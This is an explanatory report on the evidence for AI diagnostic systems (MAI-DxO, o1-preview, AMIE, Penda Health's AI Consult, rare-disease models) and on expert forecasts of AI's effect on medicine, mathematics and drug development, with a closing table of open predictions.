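Specialists had already solved all 304 published cases, so MAI-DxO found nothing new in them. Of the 21 doctors it outperformed in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. Such doctors would normally refer these cases to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team, but nobody has yet compared it with a team.

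The model may also have read the cases during training. Nori and colleagues checked for this in 2025 by holding back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest, which is good evidence that memory did not explain its 2025 score. The check is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 and could have trained on text from the whole period the cases cover. Memory is less likely to explain the results on the emergency cases, because those come from a hospital database that researchers need permission to use.

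A subtler problem is that the gatekeeper could hint at the diagnosis. At first it answered "not available" when the published record did not mention a test, which revealed that the real doctors had not thought the test worth ordering. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper make up a plausible result instead, without marking it as invented. But the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, so its invented results could be biased towards it. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given the diagnosis away. They could catch an obvious hint this way, but probably not a slight bias spread over many answers. The gatekeeper also answers every specific question accurately and in clinical language, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and hide what embarrasses them.

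The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but the researchers selected them too. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that they included only admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded those who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records are wrong as often, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly would lose points on nearly a fifth of them.

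Neither set includes patients who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong. Most visits to a family doctor involve such patients, and much of the doctor's skill lies in recognizing them without ordering a scan. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm.

Microsoft's next study should answer some of these objections. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO while they go through the usual triage, tests and treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, already expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

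### Seventy-six patients in a Boston emergency room

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel tested o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2024, on real emergency records. *Science* published the study in April 2026. For 76 patients, the model and two experienced hospital physicians each read what the record contained at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they listed the most likely diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source.

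The magazine Reason reports that at the first stage the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of the patients, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the two physicians. By admission, when more information was available, the model reached about 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 12 points to about three. Doctors would value help most at the first stage, when they know least. But the model's lead over the better physician at that stage was only nine patients, so luck may account for part of it.

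These were real, messy records, which made them a better test than a published puzzle. But the two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors, and they worked from text alone. They couldn't see how ill the patient looked, as an emergency doctor would on entering the room. An emergency doctor also has to start by ruling out whatever could kill the patient in the next few hours. The eventual diagnosis can wait, and a list of possible diagnoses that includes it may still omit a more immediate danger.

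Other tests suggest that models are less reliable at listing possible diagnoses than at giving final answers. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases, presented in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly when asked what else the patient might have. In the Harvard-led study, o1-preview included the right disease on its list for 78% of a set of published cases, while doctors managed about 30%. The two findings are compatible, because a list can contain the right disease and still omit several others that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

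Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one of the emergency patients, who had lupus and whose diagnosis the model got right. The model read the patients' records after their hospital visits, so it didn't affect their treatment. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for doctors, recommends using such models for second opinions until someone has tested them on new patients.

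### Doctors with a chatbot at hand

AI advice helps doctors only if they use it well. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 American doctors work through written cases with their usual references, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors given GPT-4 used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of pasting in the whole case.

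Training may partly fix this. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan gave doctors 20 hours of instruction in using language models. Those who then had access to GPT-4o scored about 71% on written cases, compared with 43% for those who had only the usual references. But in another of the group's trials, doctors with the same training received AI advice that was deliberately wrong in half of the cases. They averaged 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors. The radiologists who received wrong suggestions about mammograms also did worse.

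### Forty thousand visits in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI ran the largest study of a language model in clinical use. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Some clinicians had a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others did not. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors.

The tool, AI Consult, ran inside the clinic's record system and checked the clinician's notes at set points in each visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for minor advice, and red for something the clinician had to look at before going on. The clinician still made every decision. Penda made the tool run automatically because clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves and mostly did not.

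Independent doctors then read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14, which would be a large gain for software that costs little to run. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which their first notes set off a red warning fell from about 45% to 35%, whereas in colonoscopy researchers suspect that doctors who use AI lose skill.

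However, the reviewing doctors saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will make care look better even if nothing else has changed. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference may be due to chance. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway. Researchers would have to reach about 24,000 patients in each group to confirm a difference that small if patients' results were independent, and more in practice because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Penda has since set up a randomised trial with PATH, a global-health charity, to measure how the tool affects patients' health.

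A randomised trial in Chinese clinics, with about 2,000 patients, tested a chatbot on taking patients' histories, a simpler task than diagnosis. The chatbot interviewed people before they saw a specialist and sent the doctor a summary. Consultations fell from an average of 4.4 minutes to 3.1. The trial is good evidence that a language model can take a useful history from a real patient, but it did not test whether the patients got better diagnoses.

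### AMIE meets real patients

Google built AMIE to interview and diagnose patients. In its first large test, which *Nature* published in 2025, actors playing patients held text conversations with AMIE and with 20 primary care doctors. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy and empathy. Doctors rarely consult by text chat, though, so the format favoured AMIE.

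A trial with real patients followed, again at Beth Israel. Inc. Russia reports that *The Lancet* published it in October 2026. According to a preliminary report in March, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it, but none had to be stopped. Researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later and found that AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of them, and its first three suggestions included it for 75%.

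Doctors who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as those of the patients' own doctors, but judged the human plans more practical and cheaper. The patients' doctors had the advantage of examining them, but had also seen AMIE's summary before the visit, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent. The trial had no control group and was mainly meant to test whether the conversations were safe. Even so, it could have missed a rare but dangerous mistake. If AMIE made one in every 50 conversations on average, a run of 100 would contain none about 13% of the time.

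AMIE scored far above doctors when actors played the patients, and roughly level with them in the clinic. This is probably the best single indication of how much of a lead on simulated cases survives with real patients, but it is only one comparison, and the doctors and patients differed between the two settings. The evidence is also geographically narrow, because the o1-preview study, the AMIE trial and Microsoft's planned study all take place at Beth Israel, and the 325 emergency cases come from its records. Google has announced a larger randomised study with Included Health, an American company that offers online medical appointments.

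### Patients on their own

Many people consult a chatbot without involving a doctor. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this works in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and asked each to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

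When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than people without the models at naming a condition or choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, people often left out details that the model needed, and when the model mentioned the right condition among several, they often failed to pick it out. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain. One reported a sudden headache, the worst ever, and the model told that person to go to hospital. The other described a terrible headache without saying that it had started suddenly, and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

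All three models are now old, and newer ones ask more questions, which should help with the missing details. The participants were also acting out an illness they didn't have, so they could not notice a symptom that the description left out. But when Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients did much better than the real people. A test that uses a simulated source, like MAI-DxO's, can therefore overstate how well a system will do when a person has to supply the findings.

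### Diagnoses that specialists had missed

The best-known example of a chatbot outdoing specialists is the case of a boy called Alex, who saw 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. In 2023 his mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it as a child grows. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated. The diagnosis counts as a new find under the definition used here.

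Such stories can't show how often chatbots succeed. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If it gave one in 100,000 of them a correct diagnosis that doctors had missed, there would be 400 such stories a day, and nobody would hear about the people it misled.

Studies of rare disease come closer to measuring how often AI finds diagnoses that experts miss, though most use patients whose diagnosis is already known. DeepRare, a science agent from Shanghai that *Nature* published in 2026, searches medical databases for diseases that match a patient's symptoms and genes. In a set of cases that experts had already diagnosed, it put the right disease first in 64%, compared with 55% for experienced rare-disease doctors. SHEPHERD, a narrow model from Harvard, was tested on patients whom many specialists had failed to diagnose before experts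 at the American Undiagnosed Diseases Network succeeded. Given a list of suspect genes for each patient, it ranked the right one first for 40% of them.

Unsolved cases are a harder test, and popEVE, another narrow model from Harvard, has the strongest result. It compares the same protein across many species to find which changes have persisted through evolution, then uses data on human variation to estimate how harmful a mutation is relative to those in other genes. Its developers ran it on genetic data from about 31,000 families with a child who had a severe developmental disorder. In cases where doctors already knew which new mutation had caused the disorder, popEVE ranked that mutation as the child's most damaging 98% of the time. It also pointed to 123 genes that nobody had firmly linked to such disorders, and other researchers had confirmed 25 of them by the time the paper appeared in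 late 2025.

Those 25 genes are good candidates for findings that experts missed, since specialists had studied the same families for years with the usual statistical methods. Those methods need several children with mutations in the same gene, but popEVE can flag a gene from a single child. For the other 98 genes, families have a strong lead but not yet a diagnosis.

Claims that AI has solved old cases need to account for how many could have been solved by re-examining them without it. Laboratories keep discovering disease genes, so a patient whose results meant nothing in 2018 may have an obvious diagnosis now. In 2025 a European consortium, Solve-RD, reported on 6,004 families whom earlier genetic testing had left without an answer. By systematically re-analysing the old data with ordinary software and panels of experts, it found a diagnosis for 506 of them, or about 8%. An AI system that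 solves 8% of a hospital's old cases may therefore only be applying discoveries published since the cases were first analysed. A hospital could test this by giving the same cases to the system and to a team of geneticists with up-to-date databases, then counting the diagnoses that only the system reached.

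## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

People who disagree about when AI will cure a disease are often forecasting different events. An AI developer may predict a capability, such as a model that can design a drug molecule without help. A scientist may predict a validated find, meaning other laboratories confirm that the molecule works as proposed. Investors want to know when regulators will approve a product, and patients when the disease will be gone.

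One forecaster could be right that AI will design good drugs by the end of 2026, and another could be right that none of them will reach a pharmacy before 2035. Suppose a company's AI system designs a promising molecule in December 2026. The company spends 18 months testing it in animals and making enough for human trials, so the first volunteer takes it in mid-2028. If trials and regulatory review take seven years, as in the earlier example, approval comes in mid-2035.

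Insilico announced rentosertib in early 2021, and the main Phase III results are due around October 2029, so approval is unlikely before 2030.

A disease can still kill many people after a cure is approved. Since the mid-2010s, doctors have had antivirals that cure nearly all cases of hepatitis C, yet the World Health Organization estimates that the infection killed about 240,000 people in 2022. Many of them had never been tested for it.

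### OpenAI's "very small discoveries"

OpenAI predicted in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. The company was "pretty confident" that systems would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but said it could be wrong.

OpenAI didn't define what counts as a very small discovery. A reasonable test is whether the result was new, the AI supplied the central idea, and someone other than the developer confirmed it. By that test, the prediction for 2026 came true in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture at the top of Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems, and Epoch AI ran the attempts and had a computer check the proof. If anything, the prediction was too cautious, since Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result "massive".

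But the prediction was also easy to get right, because a single success anywhere in science would be enough. AlphaEvolve had arguably provided one six months earlier with its method for multiplying matrices. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* is stricter and requires an AI system to drive the work from hypothesis to paper. People may choose the broad field and provide laboratory access, but they may not supply the main idea. AlphaEvolve narrowly fails this test because people chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the answers.

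Outside mathematics, the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September comes closest to meeting this standard. Anthropic's agents noticed the pattern themselves, but nobody knows what the system does, and a group in Copenhagen may have found it first. So the evidence that AI made even a small laboratory discovery in 2026 is much weaker than the evidence in mathematics.

The 2028 prediction has the same problem, because "more significant" could mean almost anything. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, the prediction came true two years early. OpenAI also promises faster progress in drug development and materials science in its post, so a fairer test would require a discovery in one of those fields that other laboratories confirm and then use in their own research.

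In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Critics think AI cannot choose research questions, so a success would be important evidence if people outside the company could check it.

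### What the expert panel expects

The most systematic forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for predictions tied to specific dates. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts of the share of sales of recently approved American drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert predicted 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the public predicted 15% and superforecasters 45%. This was one of the few questions on which superforecasters were clearly more optimistic than the experts. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter expecting 10% or less and another quarter expecting 50% or more.

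These figures are a weaker measure of AI's ability than they seem. Some panellists gave high figures because they think every drug company will use AI by 2040, as every company now uses computers. A sceptic could agree and still believe chemists would have found the same drugs without AI. Sales can also depend on one or two very popular products, so a single AI-designed weight-loss drug might outsell dozens of AI-designed treatments for rare diseases.

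*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines the question as covering drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. On a strict reading, this excludes zasocitinib, which Nimbus had identified by 2020. A drug discovered in 2023 would have to reach the market in about seven years, instead of the usual 12, to have any sales in 2030. The 5% forecast for 2030 therefore looks high unless the judges read the definition loosely.

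The panel also gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Panellists who gave low figures noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. Those who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one. OpenAI, not DeepMind, announced its Navier–Stokes proof 20 months after that statement, slightly later than Hassabis had predicted.

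The panel's forecast for 2027 will probably still count as correct. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question depends on the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication. A proof announced in September 2026 therefore can't count before late 2028. The superforecaster, Dan Mayland, noticed this rule and put the chance at 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

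The rules could also complicate scoring for the later dates. If AI only assisted, five specialists must agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If Alessandro Maria Masullo's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, turns out to be correct, the specialists might reasonably decide that Claude's part in the other proof fails this test. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for its own proof. Anyone scoring the panel should therefore report separately whether AI solved a problem and whether the official conditions were met.

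### What the 23% figure means

The panel's most quoted result, which was partly a mistake, concerned a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI independently develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match to reality.

The survey asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best of three descriptions. Their average answer was 23%. A critic showed that this was an expected share of votes, not a probability, and the institute corrected its report.

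A panellist's estimate of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability she gives rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her estimate of the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. Another panellist thinks the chance is 25%, and expects 90% to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to if it doesn't. His estimate is 0.25 × 90%, also 22.5%. They give the same answer, although he considers rapid progress two and a half times as likely as she does.

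At least one panellist has said that he misread the question, and others may have done the same, so nobody can recover the probability from the published figure. The "best match" wording adds to the problem, because a world could be closest to the rapid scenario without having a new cure for cancer. The 23% is therefore not a reliable measure of how likely the experts think it is that AI will cure cancer by 2030.

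### How the panel changed its mind in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated an earlier question about how much AI would matter by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" (such as electricity) the most likely description rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters raised their estimates by more than the experts did.

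The panel still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take decades. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039.

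In one short-range forecast, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result close to that forecast, 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which had been the long-run trend. At the faster recent pace of one doubling every four months, the figure would have risen from 1.5 hours to more than six by December.

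The panel was more cautious about health. In a survey in June and July, experts forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Their median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would drive the decline in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep patients from getting treatments that already exist.

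The experts also expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 with slow progress, or to 95 with rapid progress. Ending all cancer deaths would add only about three years, so reaching 95 would require very large medical gains. They expected those gains to take most of a century, whereas Amodei expects comparable progress within a decade of powerful AI arriving.

### Hinton and the radiologists

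Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

His forecast about ability was partly right. By 2020 a Google system had outscored radiologists on past mammograms, and later systems did so on other kinds of scan. But each system handled only a narrow task, and trials of AI in routine screening came later.

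Hinton's conclusion about jobs was wrong. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. The *New York Times* reported that year that the Mayo Clinic used AI widely but employed 55% more radiologists than when he made his forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

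A study at three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time reading images, and much of the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading instantly, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. But cheaper and faster reading makes hospitals more likely to order more scans. If they ordered 56% more, and the other tasks grew in proportion, they would need 100 radiologists again.

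Hospitals also have to buy each program, connect it to their records, train staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Hinton's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and it left out these steps. A radiologist who began specialist training in 2016 would have been ready to work at about the time Hinton expected AI to take over, so following his advice would have left hospitals with fewer new radiologists just as demand was growing.

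Drug developers have made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped Isomorphic Labs would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, he moved the date to the end of 2026. Both dates were for the start of trials, which comes years before approval.

Forecasts about medicine can also be too pessimistic. In the spring of 2020, many specialists thought that even 18 months was optimistic for a COVID-19 vaccine, but the first national authorization of a fully tested one came that December. Forecasts based on the usual pace can fail when institutions change how they work, as they did in the pandemic.

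### Why forecasters underestimated test scores

Experts have mostly made the opposite mistake on benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%, according to Murphy and colleagues.

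The fourth tier is harder than the tiers in that forecast, and the best score on it was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A model that can do this would presumably pass 75% on the easier tiers, about four years ahead of the experts' date. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in the benchmark in June and reduced the fourth tier from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't account for most of such a large rise.

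Experts expected slower progress on FrontierMath than AI made, but the fastest forecasts were too early. The question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved to "no".

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress on other tests. In 2022 superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. In late 2025 LEAP's experts predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed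 out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

These mistakes happen partly because test scores rise unevenly. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem double at regular intervals. Three doublings raise a score of 2% to only 14%, but the next three raise it to 57% and three more to 91%. A forecaster who sees the score move from 2% to 14% may expect it to keep gaining 12 points at a time, even though most of the rise is still to come. Developers also concentrate on well-known tests, particularly ones a computer can mark.

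An event given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so its happening doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The forecast still gets a poor Brier score, where lower is better: 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Forecasts that were too low on several tests are stronger evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too slow. But this evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests, because faster general progress in AI raised all the scores at once, and a forecaster who didn't expect it would be wrong about every test.

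This record is a good reason to move experts' dates for test scores earlier, but not to move their dates for cures by as much, because drug trials don't speed up when a model gets better at mathematics. Hinton's error suggests moving forecasts about adoption later. LEAP's forecast of drug sales in 2040 could contain both errors, with AI improving faster than the experts expect and drug companies taking longer to turn that improvement into approved products.

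### Forecasts that are still open

A useful forecast includes a date, an event that people on both sides of the question would recognize, and a judge other than the forecaster. It also includes a probability, so that cautious forecasters get credit for admitting doubt. Most public predictions about AI lack at least one of these. The dates in the table below are the forecasters' own or follow from what they said. Many forecasters did not say what would count as success, so the last column proposes a test for their forecasts.

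| Forecast | Date | Result that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: major deployments of Microsoft's diagnostic AI | 2027 | Hospitals use it in routine care, outside a study |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Outside specialists accept findings for which the system chose the question and designed the experiments |
| OpenAI: "more significant" discoveries | 2028 onwards | Other laboratories confirm a find outside mathematics and build on it |
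| LEAP experts: 20% chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 2030 | The Clay Institute accepts a solution, and specialists confirm AI's part in it |
| Narasimhan: drug development takes eight years instead of 12, and 12% of drugs entering trials succeed instead of 8% | about 2036 | Industry averages for completed programmes |
| Amodei: cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" | November 2036 | Rates of death and disability from each disease |
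| LEAP experts: AI-discovered drugs make up 25% of sales of recently approved US drugs | 2040 | Sales figures, with a record of how AI contributed to each drug |
| Lauterbach: medicine cures cancer and dementia or makes them rare | 2045 to 2055 | The same rates for cancer and dementia |

Evidence on Amodei's forecast should arrive well before 2036. For new treatments to nearly end these diseases by then, regulators would have to approve them by about 2034 to leave time to reach patients. If trials and review still take seven years, human testing would have to begin in 2027. At the exceptional pace of imatinib, which took three years, it could begin as late as 2031. If the forecast is right, early trials by then should show drugs for all four kinds of illness having much larger effects than today's treatments.
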